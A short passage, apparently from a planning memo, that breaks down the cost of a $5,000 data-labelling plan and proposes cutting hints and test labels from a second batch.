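Nearly half of the labels in this plan aren't used for training. At 50 cents each, the reference questions, repeats, hints and test labels cost $2,440 of the $5,000. A second batch under the neutral instructions could drop the hints and test labels, leaving the reference questions and repeats, which take up 16 per cent of the work.
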